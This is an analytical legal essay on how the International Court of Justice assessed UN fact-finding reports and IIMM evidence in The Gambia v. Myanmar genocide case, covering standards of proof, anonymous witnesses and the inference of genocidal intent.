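| Share of true accounts believed | Share of false accounts believed | Strength of an accepted account | Probability it is true, from even odds |
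|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 times likelier if true | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 40% | 2% | 20 times | 95% |

The trusting commission in the middle row misses hardly any real incidents, but its findings prove little because it would have believed most false accounts too. The sceptical one in the last row misses more than half of the real incidents, so the absence of a village from its report is weak evidence that nothing happened there, but its positive findings are strong evidence. No commission knows its own figures, but one that describes 30 accounts it rejected, and explains why, gives judges some idea of how it treats doubtful evidence. If a report describes no rejected accounts, the commission may have left them out, and judges could usefully ask whether it did.

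### Getting at the evidence underneath

Judges can learn more from the original interviews than from a summary. For example, a witness who "described killings" in the summary may have heard shots from a hiding place and seen the bodies later. That testimony is still good evidence that people were killed, but it is weaker evidence of who shot them.

The main objection to disclosure is that the commission promised its witnesses confidentiality, and some of them have relatives still living under the government they accuse. Breaking this promise could get someone killed, and fewer people would talk to future investigators. The judges therefore cannot treat a refusal to hand over interviews as a sign that the investigators have something to hide.

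The Court can protect witnesses to some extent. Article 59(1) of its Rules allows private hearings, a power that *The value of public hearings* describes as broad. Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar* reports that witnesses in the Rohingya case testified in closed session. A closed session keeps out the public and the press, but the state that the witness fears is normally still in the room. If the judges exclude that state too, or show it only a version of the testimony with names and places blacked out, the state cannot properly test the evidence. Just Security recounts that Myanmar complained about the mission's use of anonymous witnesses.

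The problem has no complete solution, but it is smaller for some kinds of evidence. Disclosing commercial satellite images usually endangers nobody, and under Article 50 the judges could ask an expert to examine them. An expert could also read a random sample of the interview records in confidence and report how often the commission's summaries matched them, without either state seeing the names. This would protect the respondent less than cross-examination would, but more than relying on the summaries alone.

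### Calling the authors as witnesses

If the interviewees cannot safely appear, the people who interviewed them may be able to. Becker suggests calling people who worked on a report to explain its methods, not repeat its contents, either during the main hearings or at a separate hearing on the facts. The judges and both parties could ask how many people had described a given incident, who had found them, and whether a local NGO had interviewed them first. The answers would make a well-researched report harder to dismiss and help the judges avoid relying too much on a weak one.

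The ICJ has already accepted similar reasoning about scientists. In *Pulp Mills*, a case between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, scientific experts addressed the judges as members of the two states' legal teams. The International Court of Justice (2018) later recalled saying in its 2010 judgment that it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses, because the other side and the judges could then have questioned them. A UN report filed without its authors raises much the same difficulty, since nobody who reached its technical conclusions is there to answer questions.

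Live testimony "remains very unusual" at the ICJ, according to *The value of public hearings*. The Court cannot force anyone to attend, and UN staff and experts have legal immunity for their official work, so the UN would have to agree to their testifying. The head of the investigation team would usually be a better witness than a commissioner. The commissioners sign the report, but their staff often conducted most of the interviews, and a commissioner may not know how the team found people in a particular camp.

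Two days of questioning the people who wrote the main UN report would have added little delay to the Rohingya case, which took seven years. Its final hearings ran from 12 to 29 January 2026, according to the IIMM, and judgment followed almost ten months later. Collecting consent from hundreds of interviewees, however, could take many months, so the judges should ask only for statements about incidents that both matter to the outcome and are in dispute.

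An aggressive cross-examiner might press a report's author to name informants. The judges could forbid those questions, as long as they gave less weight to answers that nobody could check. They would also need to call the authors early, because an inquiry body's members disperse and forget details once the mandate ends.

### Making the other state answer

Becker argues that if a report survives this testing and no longer looks like a bare accusation, it should be able to establish a *prima facie* case. The burden of proof should then pass to the accused state, which would have to respond to the particular findings. It could no longer dismiss the whole report because of a one-sided mandate or something a commissioner had once said.

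Just Security describes a milder version, in which the burden of proof stays on the applicant throughout. Once the applicant has produced strong evidence, the respondent has a "tactical choice" between answering it and accepting a higher risk of losing. In many cases the two versions lead to the same result, but when the judges are still in doubt at the end, the respondent loses if the burden has shifted and the applicant loses if it has not.

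A real shift in the burden of proof is hard to justify for genocide, because a state could lose for failing to prove its innocence even though the judges were not fully convinced of its guilt. A shift is easier to defend on narrower questions where the respondent has the records. The ICJ shifted the burden on damages in Ituri, where Uganda had been the occupying power, and its ruling on schools in Crimea also depended partly on Russia's failure to explain the figures. Even then, the report has to be specific, because a state can check its patrol records for a named village on a named date but can do little with an anonymous claim that soldiers killed people "in several villages" over the summer.

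Adverse inferences also put pressure on a state, because its refusal to produce evidence can count against it. Suppose the judges are 80% sure that soldiers attacked a village, and they ask the respondent for the army's patrol log for that day. They think the state would refuse 90% of the time if the accusation were true and 40% of the time if it were false, perhaps because the log contains other secrets. A refusal is then 2.25 times as likely if the accusation is true, so it raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, or from 80% to 90%. If the state never releases military records to anyone, a refusal is equally likely whether or not the accusation is true, so it shouldn't change the judges' estimate.

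A refusal to produce a document is therefore evidence, but it is seldom strong enough to complete a weak case, and it supports a conclusion only about what the document would have shown. The ICJ has historically been reluctant to give refusals even this much weight. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain cited naval secrecy when it refused to produce orders the judges had asked for, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. In the Bosnian case, the judges did not even ask Serbia for complete copies of its censored minutes. The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) contains a separate passage on Myanmar's non-co-operation.

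When a state complains, as Israel did in 2024, that UN authors wrote a report without information the state held, Becker suggests that judges could ask the state for it. If the state provides the information, the judges can correct the report, and if it refuses without a good reason, they have better grounds for relying on the report as it stands.

Sometimes the respondent fails to appear, as Syria did. Article 53 of the Statute then requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law, though they need not check every detail. Becker thinks they should test the main report themselves and rely on it if it passes. They cannot be expected to find mistakes that only the absent government could have pointed out.

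According to Impunity Watch, Ko Ko Hlaing, who represented Myanmar, called the UN mission's report a "condemnation without trial". This objection has some force when judges accept a report unexamined. It is much weaker when the state has had the chance to question the report's authors, see whatever evidence can safely be disclosed, and file its own records. Judges should therefore give the respondent that chance before they shift the burden of proof or draw an adverse inference.

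## The weight given to the Myanmar mission's reports in November 2026

The Gambia needed far more from the Myanmar mission's reports in 2026 than in 2020, when the ICJ was only deciding whether to issue an interim order, and on the whole it got what it needed. In the final judgment, the judges treated the mission's lower standard of proof as a reason for some caution, but found its methods rigorous and relied on its work. They also gave considerable weight to material from a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for courts.

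### The Gambia's defence of the mission

At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers compared the mission's reports to *The Fall of Srebrenica*, the 1999 UN report to which the ICJ had given "considerable authority" in the Bosnian case. According to Opinio Juris, they stressed that the judges had valued that report for its comprehensive sources and its authors' independence. Given that precedent, The Gambia did not see Myanmar's refusal to co-operate as a reason to dismiss the mission's reports.

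The lawyers also described the mission's methods, giving figures that appear in transcript extracts on Hypothesis (2026), a web annotation service. For its 2018 report, the mission conducted 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Kingdom. It sought out people of different ethnic and religious backgrounds, members of armed groups and some former Myanmar officials. It conducted more than 400 interviews for its 2019 report.

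The comparison with Srebrenica helps The Gambia on anonymity, because the judges had accepted unnamed informants in the 1999 report. The mission was arguably also more independent, because the 1999 report was partly the UN's examination of its own failure.

The Srebrenica report drew on peacekeepers' records, and by 2007 two criminal trials had supported it. The Myanmar mission could not enter the country and relied much more on refugees' memories. The Srebrenica precedent showed that a UN report could have great authority, but not that one could provide most of the proof in a genocide case.

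The Gambia had a better argument about access. It accused Myanmar of trying to "disqualify" the UN's evidence by pointing to gaps that Myanmar's own refusal to co-operate had caused. If this worked, governments would benefit from keeping investigators out, a danger that had already arisen over Crimea.

Eleven other states intervened in the case, and some argued that UN reports can be especially credible because they come from a "disinterested witness". Interveners may address only the meaning of the Genocide Convention, not the facts of the case, so this argument came close to the limit of their role. Although the UN had no stake in the result, many of the people its investigators interviewed had fled from the army they were describing, so the argument does not establish that the UN's sources were also disinterested.

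### Myanmar's objections

In the speech that opened Myanmar's defence on 16 January, *Case Concerning the Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, Staker (2026) accepted that UN reports had carried weight "for certain purposes in certain cases". Myanmar argued that a report does not gain weight merely because the UN or an NGO wrote it. It said judges should consider a report's source, method and quality and its writers' access to the facts, and use it only so far as it is probative and corroborated. This is close to the Court's approach in Armed Activities.

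Staker then applied the three-factor test from the Bosnian case to the mission's reports. The mission had not used a court-like process, and would not have used one even if Myanmar had co-operated. Its sources, people who said they were eyewitnesses, could not be considered neutral. Myanmar disputed what they said, and none of it was a statement against interest.

His argument about neutrality goes too far. When the judges applied this test to *The Fall of Srebrenica*, they asked whether its authors were independent but did not require the same of everyone interviewed for it. Survivors of an attack are seldom neutral about the attackers, so requiring neutral interviewees would disqualify almost every report on atrocities.

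Myanmar's most serious objection was that nobody could test the evidence. The mission's reports attribute their findings to unidentified people, and neither The Gambia nor Myanmar knew who most of them were. Myanmar could not check whether a witness had been in the village that day, had a grudge or had told the story differently elsewhere. Staker told the judges that they could therefore only reject the findings or rubber-stamp them. He asked whether any national court that respected the rule of law would convict someone of the gravest crime on such evidence.

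He rejected the complaint that this would make genocide impossible to prove. If the mission's evidence had been before the Court, he reasoned, the judges could have assessed it themselves without necessarily hearing every witness. He did not think the difficulties of doing so would have been "insurmountable".

The main difficulty was that the witnesses were afraid. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta's representative lawyer challenges the credibility of anonymous witnesses* (2026) reports that The Gambia said it had withheld names for security reasons. The Gambia also relied on an affidavit from Nicholas Koumjian, the head of the IIMM, about why Rohingya people feared giving statements. One of its witnesses, known only as MS, who could not read, testified in closed session, and the president reminded everyone present not to reveal anything that might identify the witness. Hearing hundreds of people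 this way would have been slow.

Live testimony can also be second-hand. A witness known as MN told the judges what some people had said about hearing gunfire in their village. But in court, a lawyer can ask the witness who those people were.

### Twelve statements out of 40

Myanmar also used the IIMM's material to attack the mission. Staker said the IIMM had access to the identities and accounts of all the mission's witnesses, but in more than seven years had provided only about 40 signed statements, of which The Gambia had filed just 12. He suggested that The Gambia had no case without the mission's reports.

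A small number of signed statements is weak evidence that the mission's findings were wrong, because under the IIMM's rules on consent and safety, the number also depends on how many people were willing and safe enough to take part. The IIMM describes what it shared as "representative of its wider collection".

The gap between 40 and 12 statements proves even less, because the IIMM gave the same material to both states. If the other 28 statements had contradicted the mission, Myanmar would have had strong reason to use them. But the judges could check little of the mission's work in this way, since even 40 signed statements are few compared with more than 1,275 interviews.

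Staker was right that the other evidence drew much of its importance from the mission's reports. The Gambia said that NGO reports and other items were valuable partly because they were consistent with the mission's findings. But the other evidence only had to give those findings independent support, and The Gambia did not have to prove genocide again without the mission's reports.

This is also a problem for the IIMM's statements. If the mission had already interviewed some of the signatories, their statements to the IIMM can show whether the mission summarised their accounts accurately, but they are not an independent second account of the attack.

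### Other weaknesses, real and alleged

Myanmar argued that "no reliance can be placed" on the mission's findings because the mission had used a lower standard of proof than the Court's. The strongest form of this argument concerns the mission's methods. A team that can stop investigating once it has reasonable grounds for a finding may never look for evidence that would rule out other explanations.

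The mission's lower standard of proof does not mean that judges should ignore its report. Opinio Juris calls the argument that they should "rhetorically powerful but conceptually unstable", because the ICJ has to apply its own standard whatever standard the mission used. The lower standard was also a more serious limitation where the mission inferred a general's intent than where it reported what many witnesses had seen.

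Staker complained that the reports were six or seven years old and that the mission had written them in a short time. Their age is not a defect, because the judges said in Armed Activities that they prefer contemporaneous evidence, and the mission recorded people's memories within about two years of the events of August 2017. The short deadline is a fairer criticism, since it may have left the mission less time to find witnesses and check what they said.

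He also argued that the mission had no mandate to produce evidence for court. The ICJ usually counts this in a report's favour, because its judges are wary of material prepared specially for a lawsuit. They were concerned about states collecting or shaping evidence to help themselves win. The IIMM was preparing evidence for trials, but it had no side in this one.

Staker also complained, on Myanmar's behalf, that The Gambia had filed extracts from the mission's report without the pages on the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), the armed group whose attacks preceded the army's operations. If so, that was poor practice by The Gambia, but the pages count in the mission's favour, because its investigators had evidently written about the other side's violence.

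Staker also said that ARSA had considerable control and influence in the refugee camps in Bangladesh. This could have affected the interviews, because people living near an armed group may leave out its crimes or be afraid to contradict its account. The interviews in four other countries reduce this risk, although most of the refugees had fled to Bangladesh. Judges would want to know who introduced the witnesses to the investigators and where the interviews took place.

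Myanmar's lawyers also objected to The Gambia's delegation, complaining of a "dangerous mixing of roles" because representatives of The Gambia and sources of its evidence sat on the same bench. The judgment lists members of several Rohingya organisations and of the NGO Fortify Rights as part of the delegation. An NGO that helps one side in court is no longer a clearly neutral source of corroboration, even if its research was honest. The mission was not part of the delegation, so the objection did not apply to its reports.

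Myanmar separately challenged the coverage of the mission's evidence. According to Staker, Rohingya lived in 509 places in northern Rakhine State in August 2017. By The Gambia's count, the mission had identified violence in 54 of these places, about one in ten, against people uninvolved in the ARSA attacks. Staker added that for many of the 54, the evidence described a single incident with one or very few victims.

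These figures would be good evidence against a claim that the mission had documented mass killings across the whole region. They are much weaker evidence that the other 455 places were peaceful, because the mission could not visit them and had to rely on the people it could reach.

### What the judges decided about proof

The ICJ's judgment in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2026) addresses questions of proof in paragraphs 78 to 131. Of those 54 paragraphs, 24 concern fact-finding by third parties and two concern live testimony, which suggests that most of the evidence came from third-party fact-finding.

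The parties had argued about the standard of proof. Philippe Sands, for The Gambia, said that "fully convinced" was the Court's own standard and that "beyond reasonable doubt" was a common-law formula for criminal trials, which the Court had never adopted. Myanmar replied that the two were comparable and that The Gambia avoided the criminal formula because it could not meet that standard.

According to the international lawyer Marko Milanovic in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges confirmed in paragraph 80 that proving genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence, and that the necessary level of certainty depends on how serious the allegation is. Their colleague Hilary Charlesworth had invited them to take a different approach.

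Milanovic thinks the Court has avoided the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" because it belongs to criminal trials, and that the Court's own standard is the same in practice. If he is right, Myanmar won the argument about how strict the test was, although the Court did not adopt its wording. Unlike Charlesworth, he also believes the Court would apply the same standard to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Investigators who report on those crimes should therefore not assume that a court will want less proof just because nobody has alleged genocide.

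The judges set out their general approach to outside investigators in paragraphs 97 to 100, before turning to the two UN bodies. Milanovic considers most of their discussion of evidence a restatement of orthodox views. For reports, the orthodox approach is the Bosnian test of source, process and quality. Myanmar had invoked this test against the mission, and The Gambia had in effect invoked it to support the mission, so the important question was how the judges would apply it.

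### The ruling on the mission

The judges discussed the mission in paragraphs 101 to 112. In Milanovic's summary, they said they had to be somewhat cautious in relying on the mission's findings because of its "reasonable grounds" standard. But they found its methodology rigorous and, on the whole, thought the mission more credible than similar sources the Court had used in earlier cases.

This defeats Myanmar's claim that the mission's lower standard of proof ruled out any reliance on its reports. It also means that, as in Armed Activities, a report did not need a court-like process to be credible.

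"Some caution" is a reasonable starting point, but the phrase is vague. It could mean that the judges wanted corroboration for every finding, or only for disputed ones, or that they would accept the mission's facts but form their own view of intent. A lawyer who wants to rely on a report in a later case therefore has to look at how the judges treated the findings on particular villages. The judges examined ten named places individually, which partly answers Staker's charge of rubber-stamping.

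The ruling does not fully answer his point about untested evidence. A rigorous method makes it less likely that investigators believed a false account, and judges can assess the method without knowing who the witnesses were. But a careful investigator can still be deceived, and cross-examination sometimes reveals things nobody thought to ask about in the interview. The judges could reasonably decide that this risk was small when many accounts agreed, but it remained considerable for a finding with one anonymous source.

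### The ruling on the IIMM

In paragraphs 113 to 120, the judges considered the work of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) and gave it considerable weight. The IIMM and the mission differed in several ways that matter to a court.

| | The Myanmar mission | The IIMM |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Investigate and report to the Human Rights Council | Collect and analyse evidence for courts |
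| Standard it worked to | Reasonable grounds to believe | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| What the parties received | Published reports with unnamed sources | Signed statements, analytical reports, notes on two defectors, an affidavit |
| Protection of witnesses | Names withheld | Consent, risk assessment, redactions for people at heightened risk |
| The judges' view | Rigorous method; some caution because of the standard | Considerable weight |

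Milanovic links the great weight the court gave the IIMM's evidence to the criminal standard of proof the IIMM had in mind when collecting it. The IIMM itself credits the "demanding methodology" it used for its witness statements and for six analytical reports. It had given the parties nine reports in all.

The explanation about method is more useful. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is a standard for conclusions reached after weighing all the evidence, so nobody can literally collect evidence to that standard. But investigators can work as if each witness will later face a defence lawyer. They can record what the witness personally saw, get a signature, and keep the original photograph with a note of where it came from. IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* mentions that the organisation used trained investigators who understood the standards of proof in international courts, and specialists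 in satellite imagery and other mapping data.

The IIMM also concealed the identities of some witnesses, so the judges cannot have thought anonymity alone disqualified evidence. The difference was that the judges and both parties could read an unnamed IIMM witness's detailed statement, while the mission's reports only quoted or described such accounts.

The IIMM's analytical reports are different again, because in them its staff drew conclusions from the evidence. The Gambia quoted one on the flattening of villages, in which the staff found the pattern "consistent with an organized campaign aimed at permanently erasing Rohingya presence". A strong method makes the underlying facts more reliable, but a finding of consistency is not proof. The same bulldozing might also be consistent with another explanation, and the judges still had to decide whether it was.

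Staker had argued that the IIMM's reports dealt only with ancillary matters such as hate speech, detention and ARSA's weapons, not with what soldiers had done in the villages. He left out the report on the destruction of Rohingya land and property during the 2017 operations, but he was largely right about the killings. The IIMM's evidence, which carried the most weight, therefore covered less of the case than the mission's reports did. Because the IIMM had supplied few witness statements, The Gambia still needed the mission's interviews to show how widespread the violence had been.

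Myanmar's position on the IIMM was also a little awkward. According to CNI News (2026), Staker said that Myanmar neither recognised nor co-operated with either UN body, and had cited The Gambia's evidence only to rebut it, but the IIMM says both sides relied extensively on its material. A state can use a document against its opponent without accepting all of it, but doing so makes it harder to argue that the document has no value.

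### Myanmar's refusal to co-operate

The last four paragraphs on proof, 128 to 131, concern Myanmar's refusal to co-operate with the mission. Staker had argued that Myanmar had no legal duty to co-operate, so the judges could not hold its refusal against it. Otherwise, he said, a state would in effect have to co-operate with any body the UN set up or risk losing a later lawsuit. He added that, because Myanmar had not co-operated, the mission's reports gave only one side of the story.

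The first part of this argument is reasonable, because even an innocent government might refuse to admit investigators whose mandate it considers biased.

A state is free not to speak to a mission, but it should not be able to rely on gaps in the mission's reports that it could have filled itself. The reports may well have been incomplete without Myanmar's version of events, but by 2026 Myanmar had spent years before a court that would consider anything it filed. It could have supplied its patrol records, orders and soldiers' testimony to show which findings were wrong. It did file some military reports, which The Gambia dismissed as "self-serving".

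Myanmar's duties to the Court were also stricter than any duty to the mission. The ICJ expects the parties to help it establish the facts, and its 2020 order required Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. The Standard, a Gambian newspaper, reported that The Gambia accused Myanmar of hiding evidence of genocide. In the final judgment, the judges found that Myanmar had breached this part of the order. That breach is a much better reason for suspicion than a refusal to let investigators in, because Myanmar knew by then which case the evidence concerned.

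The judges placed the passage on non-co-operation under evidential weight and dealt with the burden of proof separately, in paragraph 79. This suggests that they saw non-co-operation mainly as a question of how to read the available evidence, and that The Gambia still had to prove its claims. The IIMM's summary of the judgment mentions the breach of the 2020 order but no general reversal of the burden.

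The result is also hard to reconcile with Ukraine v. Russia, where the judges counted the UN monitors' lack of access to Crimea against their statistics. The Myanmar mission had no access to Myanmar either, yet the judges praised its methods. The best explanation is probably that Ukraine had used the monitors' figures to show which groups suffered most, whereas The Gambia used the mission's reports mainly to prove attacks.

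### How much of this was new?

Milanovic published two assessments within three days. On the day of the judgment, he wrote in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the Court's approach to fact-finding was "more flexible than in the past". On 21 November he wrote of its treatment of the two UN bodies that "none of this is terribly novel". The two views are compatible if the stated rules on reports changed little but the judges were more willing than before to infer intent from the evidence.

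The Court examined the mission's reports more closely than it had examined two earlier UN reports. In 2015 it trusted a UN rapporteur's report without discussing his methods, and in 2022 it used the UN's *Mapping Report* on Congo without discussing that report's looser standard of proof. In 2026 the judges directly addressed the mission's standard of proof and assessed its method over 12 paragraphs. Becker had asked for closer attention to method the year before. The 2026 judgment doesn't change the Bosnian test, but it gives future investigators a clearer idea of what will help their reports carry weight.

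The bigger change was how much depended on the reports. The judges had no equivalent of the ICTY's findings, so they mainly used the work of the two UN bodies. Staker told them there was "no precedent" for relying on a report like the mission's to find the core facts of such a grave case. The nearest precedent was the Croatian judgment, in which a rapporteur's report had helped to establish killings. But the genocide claim in that case failed, so the Court had never before had to rely on a UN report in this way to hold a state responsible.

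The judges also had no criminal trials to help them catch errors, so they relied mainly on the other evidence in the file and on whatever flaws Myanmar's lawyers could find in the mission's work. The quality of the mission's methods therefore mattered more than it had for any earlier UN report before the Court.

The six dissenting judges thought the majority was much too flexible about evidence. But as EJIL: Talk! explains, the main disagreement was about proving intent. On Milanovic's first reading of their joint opinion, they believed that all the evidence from the UN bodies, even if fully proven, still allowed reasonable explanations other than genocide. More interviews or a stricter standard of proof at the mission would not have changed their minds. In future genocide cases, including the pending litigation over Gaza, a change of judges could therefore threaten the majority's approach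 to intent without necessarily reducing the weight given to UN reports.

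## From reported facts to a finding of genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar

After deciding how far to trust the UN reports, the judges still had to determine what accounts of burnt villages showed about the intent of Myanmar's army. They first examined ten villages in northern Rakhine, the area near the Bangladesh border where the army carried out its 2017 "clearance operations". They then estimated the deaths, displacement and destruction across the whole area before considering intent. They relied on the UN reports mainly for the first two steps.

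### One village: Min Gyi

Min Gyi, also known as Tula Toli, lies in a bend of a river. According to the Myanmar mission's 2018 report, soldiers arrived on 30 August 2017 and trapped villagers on the riverbank. They shot the men, took women and girls into houses and raped them, and then set the houses on fire with people still inside. The mission put the number of dead in the hundreds.

Only survivors could describe the shootings and rapes, but anyone can check the burning against satellite images. These show that the Rohingya houses in Min Gyi disappeared while the homes of ethnic Rakhine neighbours, who are mostly Buddhist, remained standing. An accidental fire would be unlikely to destroy only the Rohingya houses, so the images support the survivors' claim that someone deliberately burned the Rohingya out of their homes, although they can't show how many people died.

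Myanmar's general defence was that its forces were fighting ARSA, the armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that those attacks had happened, but the presence of fighters in a village would not explain why soldiers killed people they had already captured. Milanovic points out in EJIL: Talk! that the vast majority of the killings in the case took place after capture rather than in combat.

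In January 2018, Myanmar's army also acknowledged that soldiers had taken part in killing ten captured Rohingya men at Inn Din, another of the ten villages. The admission was not direct evidence about Min Gyi, but it made it much harder to argue that soldiers on these operations did not kill captives.

The ICJ judgment has 14 paragraphs on Min Gyi, 13 on Chut Pyin and 12 on Maung Nu, and no more than six on any other place. The IIMM's summary of the January hearings names the same three villages. Concentrating on a few villages is a reasonable way to handle a large body of reports, because the judges could test those accounts closely and then ask whether the rest followed the same pattern. They concluded that the rest did. According to AFP's summary of the findings in *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026), soldiers killed and raped Rohingya, committed violence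 against children and destroyed villages.

### Deaths, refugees and destroyed villages

The Court's three main totals, which *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* lists with their paragraph numbers, are all close to the mission's.

| | The Court in 2026 | The mission in 2018 | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 10,000 (para 253) | "Up to 10,000", which it called a conservative estimate | Estimates from refugees' accounts |
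| People who fled to Bangladesh | More than 700,000 (para 262) | Nearly 725,000 by August 2018 | Counts of refugees on arrival and in the camps |
| Villages partly or wholly destroyed | About 392 (para 272) | At least 392 | Satellite images |

The number of deaths is the least certain. The mission's "up to" and the Court's "at least" mean much the same thing here, because the mission thought the true figure was probably higher than its estimate. The judges did not have a body count, but they held that the evidence supported the estimate.

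Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed refugee households in Bangladesh in late 2017 and estimated that violence had killed at least 6,700 Rohingya in the first month, which supports the mission's findings. A household survey is less likely than interviews about massacres to over-represent the worst-hit villages. But neither the survey nor the mission could interview families in which everyone had died.

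The refugee figure is much more reliable because aid workers and the Bangladeshi authorities could count the refugees in person, without relying on witnesses' memories or deciding which witnesses to believe.

The two village figures match so exactly that the Court almost certainly took its number from the mission, or from the satellite analysis the mission had used. Counting them as two sources would be a mistake. The images themselves and the IIMM's separate study of the destruction of Rohingya property provide better support.

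The images also partly address Myanmar's complaint that the mission had documented violence in only about one in ten of the places where Rohingya lived. Satellite images can show destruction even in villages where no one escaped to report it. The mission calculated that the 392 villages made up about 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine, so the evidence of destruction covered many more places than the evidence of killings.

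These totals did not have to be exact. If soldiers had killed 7,000 people instead of 10,000, they would still have killed members of a protected group, which is one of the acts that can amount to genocide. A lower figure would have mattered more for intent, because the judges treated the scale of the violence as one sign of it.

### The only reasonable inference

The judges inferred genocidal intent from circumstantial evidence (Keitner 2026, *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*), as they did not have an order from a general to destroy the Rohingya. In such cases the Court asks whether that intent is the *only reasonable inference* from what the perpetrators did. An applicant can instead prove a general plan to destroy the group (Martin 2026, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*), but few governments leave evidence of one.

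The rule comes from ordinary criminal trials, where it applies a high standard of proof to indirect evidence. In 2001, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) had to decide whether a camp official named Delić had taken part in beating a prisoner. No witness had seen him do it. The judges said his guilt had to be "the only reasonable conclusion available" from the circumstances. If another conclusion consistent with innocence was also reasonable, they had to acquit him.

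An inquiry body working on reasonable grounds does not have to find that genocidal intent is the only reasonable explanation for the evidence. Suppose someone reads all the evidence and thinks it 70% likely that the army meant to destroy the Rohingya and 30% likely that it only wanted to drive them out. That person has reasonable grounds to believe there was genocidal intent. But a judge with the same view would have to reject the claim, because an explanation with a 30% chance of being right is still reasonable.

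The mission had said that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present, which can be true even if other explanations remain open. The judges had to rule out those explanations themselves.

Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, even though the perpetrator may have had other aims as well. An army may want both to take a group's land and to destroy the group. To find genocidal intent, the judges therefore had to rule out the explanation that the army meant to expel the Rohingya without any intent to destroy them. Evidence that the army wanted the Rohingya gone did not settle that question either way. Klamberg finds that the judges on both sides accepted this distinction but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

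He argues that courts need a method for testing each alternative explanation. They should ask whether the evidence supports it and, if so, whether it excludes genocidal intent.

### What persuaded the majority

The judgment groups the evidence of intent under four headings. The right-hand column below gives a rough assessment, not taken from the judgment, of how well a plan only to expel the Rohingya would explain each kind of evidence.

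| Heading in the judgment | Evidence the judges considered | Would expulsion alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| General context | Discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations, forced displacement | Yes, quite easily |
| Selective targeting | Attacks on Rohingya villages and people; burning and razing villages and settling others in their place | Yes, quite easily |
| Acts that "violate the foundations" of the group | Sexual violence, targeting of children | Only in part |
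| Systematic nature and scale | How organised and widespread the conduct was | In part |

Razing a village and settling other people there is at least as consistent with a plan to take the land as with a plan to destroy the villagers. The third heading probably matters most, because the large-scale killing of children and rape of women attack a group's ability to continue and go well beyond what an army needs to do to empty a village.

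The judges also considered attacks on Rohingya who were already fleeing. These attacks are harder to explain if the army only wanted to expel the Rohingya, since it would have had little reason to shoot people who were leaving. However, the shootings could have frightened the next village into leaving sooner.

Myanmar's explanation, that it was fighting an insurgency, was the easiest to reject. The judges found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". ARSA's attacks could explain the timing of the operations, but not why the army burned whole villages and killed children in them.

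The majority was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy the Rohingya living in northern Rakhine, a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population.

### The six dissenters

Nine judges voted to hold Myanmar responsible for committing genocide and six voted against. The dissenters were Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress, according to Khaled Elmahmoud in EJIL: Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026). Each side had chosen one judge for the case. The Gambia's choice, Navi Pillay, voted with the majority, and Myanmar's choice, Claus Kress, dissented. The Court's elected judges voted eight to five to hold Myanmar responsible.

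According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenting judges accepted in their joint opinion that the army had seriously violated human rights. They dissented because they thought the evidence could also reasonably mean that the army was trying to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively.

The case for the displacement theory is substantial. By the Court's figures, about 70 Rohingya reached Bangladesh for every one who was killed. Massacres in some villages could have been meant to terrify everyone else into leaving, which is how the Court in 2007 understood much of the violence in Bosnia. The army then flattened the villages, making it difficult for anyone to return.

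The ratio isn't decisive, because people can intend to destroy a group and still fail to stop most of it from escaping, and the law does not require them to succeed. But if the army had wanted to kill as many Rohingya as possible, it would probably have tried harder to close the routes to the border. The majority needed evidence that some of the violence made no sense as a means of expulsion, and its best evidence was the treatment of children and captives.

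Collective punishment seems the weaker alternative. It fits the timing, because the operations followed ARSA's attacks, but it fits less well with years of discriminatory laws or the later settlement of other people on the land. Punishment also may not exclude an intent to destroy, since people can decide to destroy a group as a punishment.

The majority listed forced displacement among the factors pointing to genocidal intent, while the dissenters treated it as an explanation that left genocide unproved. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, writing in Just Security, side with the critics, arguing that the Court's new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this blurring will not necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention's protections.

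The majority's definition of the group adds to this difficulty. If the relevant "part" of the group is the population of one area, emptying that area can start to look like destroying that part, even if most of its members are alive across the border. The Court did not say this, and it repeated that displacement is not in itself an act of genocide. But the distinction between displacement and destruction matters less in practice as judges give more weight to displacement as evidence of intent.

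#### Did they attack the reports?

The dissenters mostly disputed the inference rather than the reports. They accepted that grave violations had occurred, and in both of their alternative explanations the army attacked Rohingya civilians.

The one significant exception concerned displacement. The majority held that it can cause serious mental harm, one of the acts the Genocide Convention lists. The majority pointed to the separation of families, the loss of relatives and homes, the conditions of the flight and the long period in which people could not return. The dissenters questioned whether the evidence showed severe enough harm, and Judge Nolte addressed the point in his own opinion. Elmahmoud describes them as warning against confusing the suffering that displacement causes with the material elements of genocide.

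This is partly a legal disagreement about how severe the harm must be, but investigators could help by gathering better medical evidence. When they report only that refugees were "traumatised", judges can tell little about how severe the harm was. Medical assessments of a properly chosen sample, repeated after a year or two, would let judges compare the harm with the legal threshold.

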